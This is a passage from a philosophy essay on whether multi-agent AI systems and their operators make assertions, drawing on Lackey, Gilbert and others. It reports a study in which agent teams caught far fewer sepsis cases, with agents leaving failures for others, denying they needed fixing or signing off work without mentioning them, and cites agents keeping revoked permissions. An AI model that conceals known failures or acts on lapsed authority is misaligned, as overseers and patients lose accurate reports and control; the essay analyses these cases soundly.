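The disagreement is partly about which concept needs defining. Marsili accepts that people can testify by implying something, and he thinks Lackey's definition may be the better one for testimony. Implied content matters a lot for what listeners can learn from a group, but the explicit words come first when the question is what the group has to defend. For "Library L is safe to deploy", Lackey's definition could count the implied answer about known vulnerabilities as asserted, while Marsili's covers only the claim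 about safety.

### One kind of group assertion or two

Lackey and Marsili both recognise two kinds of group assertion, one that members make together and one that a spokesperson makes for them. Garibay Garcia (2025), in *Authority and group assertion*, calls this the disjunctive view because, under it, a group asserts something in one way or the other. He argues that its conditions are neither necessary nor sufficient for group assertion.

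He argues that they are not necessary, because they leave out some assertions by research groups, which he calls "radically collaborative". Suppose that one team built the instrument for a paper, another analysed the data and a third wrote the text, so that no one person can vouch for the whole. There may have been no spokesperson, and the teams may not have composed the sentences together in the way that the disjunctive view requires. Lackey herself says that if the members of a group each write a different part of an article, the result is merely a collection of individual assertions. That would be an odd description of the paper's main finding, which may depend on all the parts.

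Lackey's conditions for joint assertion are not sufficient, because a group can meet them while speaking for an individual. Suppose three publicists work out a sentence together and issue it on an actor's behalf. They coordinate their actions and all intend to convey what the sentence says, so by Lackey's definition the assertion is theirs. But they are speaking for the actor, and journalists who doubt the statement will want an answer from him.

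Garibay Garcia replaces the two kinds with a single condition. Speakers, whether one or many, make a group assertion only if they exercise the authority to assert on behalf of a group. The publicists do not meet this condition because they had authority to speak for an individual, not a group. Members of a research group can meet it without appointing a spokesperson if they have and use the authority to publish in the group's name. In *Groups can speak*, he extends the condition to every kind of group speech act.

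The second counterexample seems stronger. It shows that we can't tell whose statement it is from the number of people who produced it, and the same holds for the number of agents in an AI system. A team of fifty agents might be speaking for one company, or for nobody. The research example depends more on how strictly one reads "together", and a defender of the disjunctive view could read it more loosely. A single condition also relies more on the concept of authority, which now has to cover laboratories as well as press officers.

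No reply to the argument seems to have appeared in 2026, but there is recent work on a related question. *Proxy Responsibility* (Garcia-Godinez 2026) examines when a principal and a proxy are each responsible for their contributions to an act that the principal performs through the proxy, such as a company filing for bankruptcy through a law firm. Even when we know whose assertion it was, we still have to determine who is responsible for what.

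### Where an AI agent's authority could come from

Lackey thinks the authority to speak for a group has many sources. Members can vote for a spokesperson or sign a contract with a lawyer. A monarch can inherit the authority to speak for people who never accepted it, and rebels can seize it. It can also grow out of habit. In one of her examples, protesters gather outside a dean's office after the university fires a tenured professor, and one of them, Mary, tells reporters, "We object." On the first day she is only giving her own view of what the others think. But if they keep meeting and nobody minds her talking to the press, at some point she becomes their spokesperson. Lackey means the authority people in fact have, whether or not it is fair, so even a bully can have it.

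The law of agency, which deals with people who act for others, is useful here, but only as a comparison. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) notes that a legal agent agrees to act under the principal's control, which software does not do. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) reports an apparent consensus that AI agents cannot be agents under common law. But Lackey's definition doesn't mention the spokesperson's consent.

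The most obvious source of authority is the operator's configuration. An operator that instructs an agent to answer customers in its chat window authorises it to speak, much as a police chief does when she appoints a spokeswoman. Lawyers call this express authority. *Provable Authority* (2026) proposes a protocol that checks an AI agent's authority in the same organisational record that governs human delegates.

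The configuration may include a written scope, such as "answer questions about software security". *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) points out that written instructions do not fully define an agent's authority, because the agent still has discretion when it acts. The law therefore recognises implied authority, which depends on what the agent reasonably understands its authority to be at that time. The spokesperson who answered the question about disease X was relying on something similar.

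A scope can also include the kinds of condition Marsili had in mind. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) distinguishes several kinds of delegation to AI agents. One is an unconditional "speaks-for". Others hold only in a given region, expire on a given date, allow only a fixed number of further delegations, or require the approval of several people.

An orchestrator could also pass authority to another agent, but *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) states that a subagent may not receive more authority than the agent that delegates to it. An orchestrator that can only divide up work therefore can't create a spokesperson. Giving an agent a task is also different from letting it speak for the group. If B is assigned to search the issue tracker and report back, B is authorised to address the orchestrator, not the user.

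Habit is a more doubtful source of authority, because it depends on whose silence counts. As with Hughes's test, the silence of subagents that never see the final message does little to establish authority. Lackey makes a similar exception for people who can't object because of trauma when someone speaks for them. The speaker may have power over them but no authority. The operator's silence does more to establish authority. Suppose an operator told its support agent to answer questions about deliveries, and the agent started answering questions about refunds too. If the operator reads the logs for months and lets this continue, it is doing something close to what the protesters did with Mary.

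These sources can conflict. Lackey imagines a country in which everyone has always let the king speak for the nation, until someone discovers that the law gives that authority to the queen. She thinks both have some claim to it and would have to settle the matter, perhaps by negotiation. Marsili says that whether the group asserted anything is as unclear as who had the authority. An AI system could easily get into this position if its configuration names one agent as spokesperson but another has been answering users for months.

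An operator can also tell the agent one thing and lead users to expect another. The law addresses this through ostensible (or apparent) authority, which, as *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) explains, arises when a principal's words or conduct represent to an outsider that the agent has authority, and the outsider reasonably relies on this. An operator that advertises a chat window as the place to get answers about software security would find it hard to avoid responsibility by citing an instruction that users never saw. *Governing AI Agents* quotes the legal scholar Simon Chesterman, who worries that agency law stops being useful just where AI is most troublesome, because principals aren't liable for acts beyond an agent's actual or apparent authority. This worry is less serious if courts readily find apparent authority.

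Ostensible authority depends partly on the audience, because it requires someone to rely on the representation. Lackey could accept that the operator's public conduct also confers authority without requiring anyone to rely on it. On her view, the agent would already be speaking for the operator when the first user arrived, even if that user ignored it.

### Access to the user's screen

In a computer system, an agent's access does not necessarily give it authority to speak for the group, even if it is the only agent that can write to the user's screen. *Overlaying Governance* notes that it is difficult to constrain everything an agent might do, and more practical to constrain which resources it can reach.

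An agent can have access without authority. For example, a fault might send a subagent's rough notes to the chat window. Access can also outlast authority. *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (2026) cites recent work in which agents kept permissions after someone had revoked them, or acted on authority that had lapsed. In some cases, this happened because a memory had lost the record of the revocation. An agent can also have authority without access. If the network fails, the interface agent can't reach the user, but it still has the authority to speak for the group.

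Lackey's view that people can seize authority makes it harder to explain why a hacker who breaks into a company's chat window doesn't speak for the company, since rebels can come to speak for a country by force. The difference is probably that successful rebels take over the role of speaking for the country, so other countries have to deal with the nation through them. A hacker who posts one message has used the company's channel, but the company still has its own spokespersons, who can disavow the message. The case would be different if the company found the message and left it up for a month.

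Access is still good evidence of authority. Users can't inspect an operator's configuration, and they can reasonably assume that whatever appears in the service's reply box is the service's reply. So if a subagent's rough notes appear there by mistake, the operator may be responsible for them under the rule about ostensible authority, even though nobody authorised the subagent to speak. The operator could prevent this by clearly labelling anything that isn't an answer.

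### Does anyone have to intend it?

Clause (i) of Lackey's definition requires the spokesperson to intend to convey p. She considers an automated case in a footnote. Three committee members each upload a piece of information to a system, which combines them and issues a public report giving s as the committee's view. None of the members is aware of s, and readers of the report learn it from the system rather than from the committee. Lackey says that, strictly speaking, this isn't a group assertion, because nobody intends to convey s.

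This is uncomfortably close to the library case, in which three reports yield one sentence. In support of her verdict that s is not the committee's assertion, Lackey observes that the committee could learn s from the report. If s were its assertion, it would then be learning from its own assertion. But that doesn't seem impossible on her own account, which allows a lawyer to assert points of law for clients who know nothing about them. The clients could hear their lawyer in court and learn something from what they are themselves asserting through her. So the verdict has to rest on the missing intention.

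An interface agent might supply the intention. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) argues against this, on the grounds that a coherent series of actions is not evidence of intentions inside the system, since humans set the objectives and decide when the work stops. On functionalist accounts, by contrast, an intention is any state that plays the right part in turning beliefs and desires into action, so an agent that composes a sentence to answer a user's question might have one. It would be awkward if people had to settle this dispute before they could tell whether a company had made a statement.

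The operator's intentions are too general. It intends its service to give users answers, and it has probably never heard of library L. In the disease X example, the company was equally ignorant, but its spokesperson specifically intended to say that smoking doesn't cause the disease. The operator also can't have the agent intend for it, because, as Hyska (2023) observes in *On Group Lies and Lying to Oneself*, people can have someone else assert things on their behalf but not intend on their behalf.

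Hyska argues against Lackey's view that a group lies only if it intends to be deceptive. In her example, a journalist asks a drug company's spokesperson whether an opioid pill is still safe if someone crushes its coating. The spokesperson guesses that it is. Most of the board knows from confidential tests that it isn't. On Lackey's account, the company has asserted something it doesn't believe, but on many accounts of group intention it didn't intend to deceive, so it hasn't lied. Hyska then adds an executive who kept the spokesperson in the dark for this reason.

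A company could exploit clause (i) with a similar trick. If assertion requires the speaker to have an intention, and software has none, the company could stop making assertions to its customers by replacing its press office with software. Customers would rely on what it told them as much as before, but the company would have no assertions to retract. Lackey wants her account to keep groups from evading responsibility, so this is a good reason to drop the clause, at least for spokespersons that are not people.

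Marsili's definition allows proxy assertion without an intention to convey anything, because his conditions do not mention one. His separate definition of assertions that members make together requires them to act intentionally, but he says that anyone who thinks a group can assert something without intending to may drop the word "intentionally". Paterson's view that speakers are those who bear certain responsibilities also suggests that a speaker need not intend to convey anything.

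We still need a way to distinguish an assertion from a random string of words that happens to appear on the screen. The phrase "in virtue of that authority" could provide one if it referred to the agent's function rather than its state of mind. Banks have relied on something like this for decades. When a computer prints "Your balance is £412" on a statement, nobody at the bank intends to tell that customer that figure, and perhaps nobody there ever sees it. But the bank set up the process that produced the statement to inform customers of their balances. A customer who finds the figure wrong can ask the bank to explain it, and the bank can't deny having said it.

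## Joint commitment as the source of a group's assertion

A spokesperson can speak for a group only if the group has a position. Ludwig thinks a group's announcement is sincere if its members are jointly committed to acting in accordance with it, but this account helps only if we know how people become jointly committed. The philosopher Margaret Gilbert has worked on that question since the 1980s. She looks at what the members of a group have done to bind one another before she looks at who speaks for them.

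### Binding oneself with others

Gilbert (2015), in *Joint Commitment*, starts with a decision by one person. Sophia decides to have lunch at Cafe Rosso, then absent-mindedly walks the other way. She has made a mistake, even if she only chose the café on a whim. But it was her decision, so she can change her mind whenever she likes.

A joint commitment binds two or more people together. In the basic case, they create one when each openly expresses readiness to enter into it and it is common knowledge among them that all have done so. Roughly, this means that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. For example, Bob and Lily are jointly committed to dancing once he says, "Shall we dance?" and she answers, "Yes! Let's." The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Intentionality* adds that people can express their readiness at different times, that silence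 is sometimes enough, and that even someone who joined under pressure is committed.

Unlike Sophia, neither Bob nor Lily can cancel the commitment alone, unless they have an understanding that allows it. If a builder says he has had enough and walks off the site, he and the rest of his crew are still committed to building the house.

Each party can also demand that the others do their part, and rebuke them if they don't. Suppose Anna and Marco have agreed to wait together for Roberta, and Marco starts to leave. Anna can say "Don't walk away!" and, if he asks what business it is of hers, remind him of what they agreed. Gilbert distinguishes having the standing to object from having a good reason to do so. If Marco were leaving to help someone who had collapsed, Anna would still have that standing, but it would be wrong of her to object.

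Not every shared obligation is a joint commitment. If two strangers can save a drowning person only by working together, morality may require them to make a plan, but in Gilbert's sense they are not jointly committed until they have committed themselves.

People can jointly commit to believing something "as a body", which means they undertake to speak and act together as a single believer would. Townsend (2015), in *Joint Commitment and Collective Belief*, quotes Gilbert's example of Roz and Mark. Roz thinks it is never right for one country to take up arms against another. Mark says forcefully that a defensive war can be justified, and Roz, who doesn't want an argument, says, "Yes, indeed." According to Gilbert, each of them can now truly say, "We believe that a defensive war is justifiable," even if neither personally believes it. Roz may still voice her disagreement, but she has to signal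 that it is her personal view, and Mark can complain if she doesn't.

A group doesn't necessarily believe what most of its members believe, according to Gilbert, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives her example. A company sets up one committee on its dress code and another on its telephones, and by coincidence they have the same members. All of them think that spandex is unsuitable for the office, and they all know that they agree. The dress code committee could hold this view without the telephone committee having any view about spandex. Similarly, a team of five agents running the same model doesn't have a view about library L just because all five would give the same answer if someone asked them about it.

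### From a shared view to an assertion

Roz and Mark could share a view without asserting it to anyone else. The link to assertion lies in the duties Gilbert describes. As Townsend notes, Gilbert says each party must speak as one of several "mouthpieces of the body" would. So if a neighbour asks Mark what he and Roz think about war, and he answers for both of them, the joint commitment settles what he should say. Nobody has to appoint a spokesperson, because any party can express the shared view.

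Tollefsen (2019), in *Can Groups Assert That P?*, starts instead from theories of assertion. She compares four and argues that the one based on commitment is the easiest to extend to groups. She therefore requires a group to be committed to the truth of what it asserts and, like Brandom, understands that commitment as a responsibility to give reasons. Marsili points out that this is only a necessary condition, and he leaves open how a group comes to undertake such a commitment. Gilbert's account could explain this, since it holds that members undertake a commitment together by openly expressing to one another their readiness to do so.

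However, the two commitments are owed to different people. Roz and Mark owe it to each other to keep to their shared view. If Mark tells the neighbour that defensive war is justifiable, the neighbour can ask "How do you know?", despite having made no joint commitment with them. Mark has to answer because he told the neighbour something. A joint commitment can therefore explain what a group's view is and why its members may object when one of them misstates it, but it doesn't by itself explain what the audience may demand.

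Groups also assert things that their members have never considered, as Philip Morris does in Lackey's example of disease X. A defender of joint commitment could reply that the company's members may have committed themselves in advance to whatever their spokesperson says about smoking. Gilbert allows people who are already jointly committed to let one of them create further commitments for all. For example, if Jane tells her husband Tom, "You decide where we go," and he says "Okay!", Tom's choice then commits them both. On this view, the spokesperson's authority comes from joint commitment. That fits an elected chair quite well, but not a king who inherits the right to speak for people who never agreed to it.

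Miranda Fricker gives joint commitment a larger role, holding that a group can testify on a subject only if its members are jointly committed to being trustworthy about it. Lackey objects that this confuses testifying with testifying well. That seems right, since a company that has never cared whether its advertisements are accurate still makes claims in them.

### Committing to a belief or to its truth

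Townsend thinks Gilbert's account of belief has the members committing to the wrong thing. His argument starts with a single person, who might conclude that it would be good to believe their work is going well, and so commit to having that belief. They don't yet believe it, because they have only considered whether the belief would be useful.

The same can happen to a group. The people in a tobacco company might realise that it would be best for business if they believed as a body that smoking does not cause cancer, and jointly commit to doing so for that reason. They would meet Gilbert's definition without ever having asked whether smoking causes cancer, so it would be strange to say that the company now believes it doesn't.

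Earlier critics had made a similar objection to the example of Roz and Mark. They said that belief aims at truth and nobody can believe something at will, whereas Roz decided to agree in order to avoid an argument. Gilbert replied that avoiding an argument was Roz's own motive for joining in, not the group's reason. This reply does not answer Townsend's objection, which concerns what the members commit themselves to, whatever their motives.

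Townsend proposes that people collectively believe p if and only if they are jointly committed to p as true. This draws on Pamela Hieronymi's idea that anyone who settles the question of whether p thereby believes p and becomes answerable for it. One of Gilbert's examples shows how a group might do this. Delegates from three allied states each want to stop bombing a certain country, for reasons of their own. Without discussing those reasons, they ask whether the bombing is likely to achieve the alliance's goal, and conclude that, given their opponents, it isn't. Together they have settled a question about the bombing, whatever each of them wanted. Roz and Mark don't seem to have settled anything about war, and Townsend accepts that his definition would probably exclude them. He also suggests that Gilbert could agree with him if emulating a believer of p simply means being committed to p as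 true.

The same difference could arise between two teams of agents. An operator tells one team, "Our position is that L is safe. Keep your answers consistent with it." The operator asks the other team whether L is safe, and its agents discuss the evidence until they agree that it is. Both teams may then tell users the same thing. But if someone finds a confirmed vulnerability in the issue tracker, the second team has to reopen the question or explain why the vulnerability doesn't matter, while the first team only has to find wording that fits the position.

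For assertion, this difference is less important than it is for belief. A tobacco company that publicly denies that smoking causes cancer has made an assertion, whether or not anyone there looked into the question. It has to be able to assert things it doesn't believe, or it could never lie. *Group belief reconceived* (2022) amends the joint commitment account of belief to answer Lackey's charge that the account cannot distinguish a group's beliefs from its lies. An account of assertion has to cover both lies and statements the group believes.

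### Sentences composed together

Joint commitment seems most useful where a group speaks without a spokesperson. Lackey calls this coordinated group assertion. In her example, stranded tourists jointly spell out "We Need Help" on the beach of a desert island. By her definition, a group asserts p in this way if and only if its members coordinate their individual acts so that they all reasonably intend to convey p together through those acts. A research team can do the same by writing a single sentence together in a shared document.

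Marsili calls these collective assertions. The members must jointly and intentionally meet his three conditions for assertion, rather than intend to convey something. He notes that Tollefsen would distinguish two of the usual examples, because demonstrators who shout a slogan in unison each perform a speech act, while two scientists who write an article together perform only one between them.

For Ludwig, what sets collective speech acts apart is that every member takes part. Someone who stays silent while the others chant may be at the protest, but does not belong to the group that is chanting. By this test, subagents A, B and C did not make the statement "No known unpatched vulnerabilities were found" together, because the summarizer wrote it alone. (On Garibay Garcia's view, they could still have asserted it together if they had used an authority to publish in the group's name.)

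Producing a sentence together is not enough either. Suppose an orchestrator tells one agent to write "We", another to write "Need" and a third to write "Help", without telling any of them what the others are writing. The words form the tourists' message, and the orchestrator has coordinated the work. But none of the agents could intend to convey that the group needs help, so Lackey's definition excludes them. The case would be different if three agents edited one sentence in a shared file, seeing each other's changes, until each told the others that it accepted the sentence.

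### Three reviewers and three conditions

Ludwig's chess club, whose votes produced a position that none of its members held, has a close parallel in AI.

Suppose three reviewing agents have to decide whether a company should use library L. They agree that L is suitable if and only if it has no known unpatched vulnerability, its developers still maintain it, and its licence permits commercial use. They also agree to decide each condition by a separate majority vote.

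| | No known unpatched vulnerability | Still maintained | Licence permits commercial use | All three conditions met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer 1 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Reviewer 2 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Reviewer 3 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Team | Yes, 2–1 | Yes, 2–1 | Yes, 2–1 | Yes |

Every condition passes by two votes to one, so the team's position is that L is suitable. Yet each reviewer thinks L fails one of the conditions, so they would have unanimously rejected L if they had voted directly on whether it is suitable.

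The team can still sincerely announce, "We find that L meets all three conditions." Ludwig holds that people who accept a voting procedure are conditionally committed to abiding by its outcome, even if they voted against that outcome. So each reviewer is committed to treating L as suitable in the team's work, and on Ludwig's view this commitment is all that sincerity requires. The team could not truthfully say, "All our reviewers found that L meets the conditions." A user may well take the first statement to mean the second, so it would be better to mention the votes.

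With a direct vote, the team could just as sincerely announce that L does not meet all three conditions. But it would have trouble saying which one L fails, because a majority accepts that L meets each of them. Voting on the conditions separately makes it easier to give reasons, since two reviewers can defend each answer.

It can also be more accurate. Suppose each reviewer is right about each condition 90% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. One reviewer working alone would get all three conditions right about 73% of the time, and the majority about 92%. The benefit would be smaller if the reviewers tended to make the same mistakes, as they may well do when they all run the same model.

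A sincere announcement can still be false. Reviewers 2 and 3 may have checked only the public vulnerability database, while Reviewer 1 read the issue tracker. In that case, they outvoted the only reviewer with the relevant evidence. On Townsend's version of joint commitment, the team's members would be committed to the claim about L as true, so the team would have to respond to that evidence and not just count votes.

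This assumes that the reviewers accepted the procedure. If an orchestrator only collected and counted nine verdicts from three agents, the table would look the same, but the agents would not have committed themselves to anything.

### What subagents know about one another

Gilbert calls a joint commitment a commitment of the will, and software may not have a will. Many agent systems also don't meet the requirements of her account that we can check from outside.

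When Bob asks Lily to dance, he understands that they will be jointly committed only if she accepts. A subagent that has never heard of the other subagents can't express readiness to be committed with them. It might at most be jointly committed with the orchestrator. In the library case, A, B and C exchange no messages, so on Gilbert's account they have no shared view of L that "Library L is safe to deploy" could express.

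Sending every subagent the same instruction doesn't make the instruction common knowledge. If five employees each receive the same memo privately, they all know what it says, but none knows that the others have read it. If the manager reads it aloud at a meeting, they all see one another hear it. An orchestrator could get closer to common knowledge by adding, "Your four teammates have also received this message," if the agents can rely on that being true.

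Even then, the agents would only have common knowledge of what someone wants them to do. Like the strangers who see a person drowning, they may all be under a requirement without having committed themselves. To be jointly committed, they would also have to respond to the instruction where the others could see their replies. It would not matter that they had little choice, since Gilbert counts commitments people make under pressure.

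A hierarchy also differs in how a commitment can end. An orchestrator may be able to stop a subagent or give its task to another without asking anyone, and an operator can shut down the whole system. Gilbert's exception for special understandings or her example of Jane and Tom might cover this, but only if the subagents had first jointly accepted the orchestrator's role.

Raimo Tuomela raised a related objection about large companies. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, IBM can believe that its profits are down without every worker on the assembly line expressing readiness to believe so. Gilbert suggests that the joint commitment may belong to the board of directors, and that a convention makes the board's belief the company's. An agent hierarchy could copy this if several agents at the top agreed on a view, but a single orchestrator could not, because a joint commitment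 requires at least two parties.

An agent can write a rebuke to another, such as "You said you would test this module, and you didn't," but the wording alone doesn't give it the standing to rebuke. Gilbert points out that a robber who says "Give me your money!" has no standing to demand it. An agent that the orchestrator has made a reviewer gets its standing to reject another agent's work from that role, but a party to a joint commitment needs no such role to rebuke another party.

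A team of peers comes much closer to what Gilbert describes. Suppose the teammates in one of Claude Code's agent teams are investigating a bug, and each tells all the others that it accepts the same explanation and will treat the matter as settled. If one of them then starts working on a different explanation without telling the others, any of them can point to what they agreed. At least outwardly, this is very similar to the case of Anna and Marco.

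### A group chat and private messages

Even peers may fail to commit as a group if they use the wrong channel. Cignarale and Rincon Galeana (2026) formalize this in *A Dynamic Deontic Simplicial Logic for Joint Commitments*, with an example about a party.

Alex invites Baldo and Carla in a group chat. If Baldo accepts and Carla declines, Alex and Baldo are jointly committed to coming, and Carla is committed to staying away. If Carla doesn't reply, she is not committed either way. If each pair arranges things in private messages, every pair has a commitment, but no commitment joins all three.

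In the logic, a point stands for one agent's commitments, a line for a commitment between two agents, and a filled triangle for a commitment among three. The private messages form the three sides of an unfilled triangle. A group is jointly committed to something in a given arrangement if all its members are present and the thing holds there and in every other arrangement that includes the same points for those members. An absent agent therefore has no commitment, which differs from being committed to refusing. Two agents can also be jointly committed to something that neither is committed to alone.

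The treatment of Carla's silence seems stricter than Gilbert's account, which allows some people to express readiness by saying nothing. The two views are consistent if silence counts only when everyone knows that it means consent, as when the chair of a meeting asks for objections. An AI agent's silence is usually harder to interpret, because the agent may agree, may have crashed, or may not have read the message yet.

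Cignarale and Rincon Galeana assume that the agents know of their commitments from earlier communication, so a protocol must do more than record a commitment. Their formulas concern what particular agents will do, such as Alex attending a meeting at 15:00. The formulas could express the reviewers' commitment to act as if L were suitable, but they are not designed to express a commitment to the truth of a claim about L.

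### Who checks the joint result

According to Gilbert, each party to a joint commitment must do its best, together with the others, to see that they fulfil it. That can take more than finishing one's own part. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence about whether AI agents do this. It compares a single agent with a team of a project manager and eight coders on the same task, all running the same model. The manager split the work into eight modules, and the coders could not message one another. The experiment covered five Claude models, with about 30 runs for each combination of model and set-up.

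One task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. The agents had 400 patient records to work with, and the researchers tested the program on 100 others, 28 of whom had sepsis. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases while keeping the average cost to $1,000 per patient. It could not do both, because treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Treating only the 27 patients needed to reach 95% would bring the average to $1,445, so the agents had to decide how much safety to give up.

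The teams usually gave up more than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model, the share of sepsis cases the program caught was about 59 percentage points lower for teams than for single agents. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7 and 35 with Opus 4.6, but only about 5 with Opus 4.1 and 1 with Sonnet 4.6.

To find out why, the researchers had another model read the transcripts and note whether any agent had run the finished program on real data, seen that it was failing patients, and tried to fix the problem. With Mythos Preview, teams did each of these less often than single agents. An agent that saw the problem might say that somebody else should fix it, argue that it didn't need fixing, or sign off its own work without mentioning it. Averaged over the five models, the share of cases caught was 24 points higher for single agents than for teams. Controlling for testing,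 noticing and fixing reduced the difference to 4 points, so the three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the gap. This doesn't prove that the behaviours caused the gap, because the researchers observed them rather than assigning them at random.

The pattern was weaker in a second task, building a news recommender meant to avoid misinformation. Teams did 3 to 17 points worse, depending on the model, but the same behaviours accounted for only 16% of the average gap, and that result was not statistically significant.

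In the basic design, the coders had no way to express readiness to one another. They behaved rather like contractors with separate contracts, each responsible for one module. Srinivasan and colleagues acknowledge that keeping to an assigned task can be sensible, since an agent that takes the initiative outside its task can also do damage.

A version with a group chat is a better test of Gilbert's idea, because all nine agents could read and post in the same place. With the chat, the share of cases caught on the sepsis task rose by 54 points for Mythos Preview, which nearly closed the gap. The share rose by 16 points for Opus 4.7 and fell by 3 for Opus 4.6. So a shared channel may make a joint commitment possible, but agents don't reliably act as if they had one. Telling every coder that it was personally responsible for the whole system's safety didn't reliably close the gap either.

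The most reliable remedy was to make one coder the safety lead, with the power to change any file, and have the manager write a safety specification for everyone. That relies more on giving one member authority than on binding all the members to one another. The other teams may still have had a joint commitment, since people who are jointly committed also let one another down, and their commitment makes it fair to blame them when they do. But the fact that every agent worked on a team's answer doesn't show that any of them checked it.

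The same researchers compared peers with a hierarchy in a third task, writing consulting proposals. One team had eleven agents on the same level, and the other had twelve, with a partner who delegated through four managers. When the instructions to Opus 4.7 put business first, the team of equals scored 0.81 points below a single agent on a seven-point ethics scale, and the hierarchy scored 0.95 points below. But some of the single-agent data were missing, and in the four scenarios with complete data the hierarchy scored higher than the team of equals. This gives little reason to think that peers take better care of the joint result. However, these agents developed their ideas in one-to-one messages, and a communications director wrote the text, so even the team of equals was closer to Alex's friends arranging things in private than to the group chat.

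## Whether the AI system asserts or its operator asserts through it

The spokesperson's role, authority and joint commitment can each help explain how one party's words become another's assertion, but they don't establish whether software can be one of the parties. If it can, "Library L is safe to deploy" may be the AI system's own assertion. Otherwise, either the operator made the assertion or nobody did.

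Everyday language lets us attribute an assertion to an AI system or to its operator. Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, imagine a woman called Lucie who applies for a mortgage on her bank's website. A program named SmartCredit gives her a credit score of 550, and another part of the system rejects her application because of it, with no human involved. We can naturally report both that the program says Lucie has a low score and that the bank says it won't lend to her. Lucie can demand reasons from the bank and take her business elsewhere if they are bad, but it is less clear how she could hold SmartCredit accountable for what it says.

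### Whether anything is bad for a chatbot

Chatbots do much more than SmartCredit. *Chatting with Bots* (Williams and Bayne, 2024) gives three reasons to take seriously the idea that they assert things. First, informing people is arguably part of what chatbots are for. Second, they seem to switch between kinds of speech, such as asking, warning, quoting and pretending, and a false sentence worries us in an answer but not in a short story. Third, they behave rather like people who have asserted something, since they can defend a claim, explain it, and withdraw it when it is shown to be unsupported.

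Butlin and Viebahn (2025) argue in *AI assertion* that this is not enough. They set two requirements. First, the speaker's outputs must have a descriptive function, which means roughly that they serve to describe how things are. A language model that has had only its initial training fails this requirement, because its outputs function only to be likely text. A model trained further for correctness may meet it. Second, those who deal with the speaker must be able to sanction it, because assertion is a social practice with norms.

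According to Williams and Bayne, Butlin and Viebahn hold that a speaker is open to sanction only if listeners keep track of its credibility, it is sensitive to this, and losing credibility is bad for it. People can keep track of how reliable a chatbot is, and some chatbots may be sensitive to this, since human ratings shape their training. But Butlin and Viebahn think nothing is bad for a chatbot, because it has no interests. To have interests, a system would probably need to be conscious, or to care about something in itself or its surroundings.

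They illustrate the last part with a thermometer that has a button for reporting wrong readings. After enough reports, it cleans and recalibrates itself. People track its credibility and it responds, but it seems wrong to say that they punished it or that it asserted anything.

More capable models don't obviously change this, since caring about one's credibility is not a skill. Companies are a harder case for the requirement. A company isn't conscious, yet most people would say it can assert things and that losing credibility is bad for it. If losing credibility is bad for a company simply because it loses customers, then interests don't require consciousness, and it is harder to explain why software couldn't have them. If the loss is bad only for the owners and staff, then nobody can sanction the company itself either. Lackey could not accept this, but Ludwig could, because he thinks a group's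 assertion commits its members and that there is no speaker beyond them.

One could also reject the emphasis on sanctions and, like Shapiro, put the duty to give reasons first. A chatbot that answers "How do you know?" with a good source at least behaves as that duty requires. This doesn't settle whether it has the duty, since a talking doll could also produce the right reply.

### Respect for the listener

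In *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, Almotahari (2025) argues that present language models can't make assertions because they are incapable of what he calls discursive respect. A speaker has discursive respect if they are disposed to give proper weight to the other person's goal in the conversation when deciding what to say, and to act accordingly. People who successfully pass on knowledge by telling one another things are cooperating, and cooperation requires this respect. Almotahari argues that a speaker must be able to pass on knowledge in this way to make assertions.

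Almotahari argues that chatbots have no discursive respect for us because, if they did, we would owe them respect in return, and he thinks we don't. We would owe it because, in a joint activity that depends on cooperation, anyone who benefits from a partner's respect and gives none back is "mooching".

Some philosophers reply that the speaker's attitudes make no difference to what a listener learns. Freiman and Miller, whom Almotahari quotes, point out that an airport announcement informs passengers in the same way whether an employee or a computer makes it. Almotahari answers that if the computer's announcement doesn't depend on cooperation, it passes on knowledge in a fundamentally different way from human assertion. Learning from the announcement might be more like reading a clock than being told something by a person.

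Even if we owe chatbots nothing, it may not follow that they lack the disposition Almotahari describes. An agent that works out why a user is asking about L, and adapts its answer to that purpose, seems, at least outwardly, to have it. We could still owe the agent nothing, because nobody loses out when we fail to reciprocate. Almotahari could reply that in that case the agent never had real respect. But then the argument, much like Butlin and Viebahn's, depends on whether anything matters to the agent.

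### Sanctioning a team that keeps changing

A sanction is supposed to reach the party that made the assertion, but in an orchestrated system that party may no longer exist. A subagent may run for a few minutes, and by the time an attacker exploits the flaw in L, the operator may have replaced the model behind every agent that worked on the answer.

Turnover alone doesn't rule out sanctions. Readers can stop trusting a newspaper because of an article by a reporter who has since left. The paper keeps its name, archive and way of working, and an AI service can too. Users never meet subagent B, so they can't track its credibility, but they can track the service's. If anything here can be sanctioned, it is more likely the whole service than one of its agents.

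People compare retraining to punishment more often than any other response, but it has a lot in common with recalibrating the thermometer. It also tends to affect later versions of the system. If a school responded to a pupil's lie by changing the lessons for next year's class, it might get more honest pupils, but it would not have punished the one who lied. In the library case, retraining might not even address the fault. The summarizer left out B's finding, and the operator might fix that by changing one instruction.

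Taking away permissions is closer to a sanction, since it can affect the same system immediately. The operator could stop the interface agent from giving advice about deployment, or require a person to approve it first. This resembles suspending a driver's licence, except that a driver usually wants to drive. Lowering the limit on a credit card protects the bank without punishing the card. So whether losing permissions is bad for an agent depends on whether it matters to the agent what it can do, and being unable to finish a task isn't enough to show that it does.

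Loss of reputation is the sanction that most resembles what human speakers face. Users stop believing the service, and other companies' agents may stop sending it work. However, most of the harm falls on the operator, which loses income and has a reason to prevent the next mistake. Loss of reputation is therefore better evidence that people can sanction the operator than that they can sanction its software.

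Agents that keep a memory, a name and their own accounts for months come closer to meeting Butlin and Viebahn's conditions. A user can remember that this agent was wrong about L. The agent can find the user's complaint in its memory and read the issue tracker next time, without anyone retraining it. This makes it more directly sensitive to criticism than a model whose successor will behave differently.

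But an agent's persistence is limited in ways a person's isn't. An operator can copy the agent and its memory, and a user's complaint to one copy won't reach the other. The operator can also restore a backup from before the complaint. Persistence doesn't make anything bad for the agent either, just as a thermometer that recorded its errors wouldn't be harmed by them.

### The operator as the speaker

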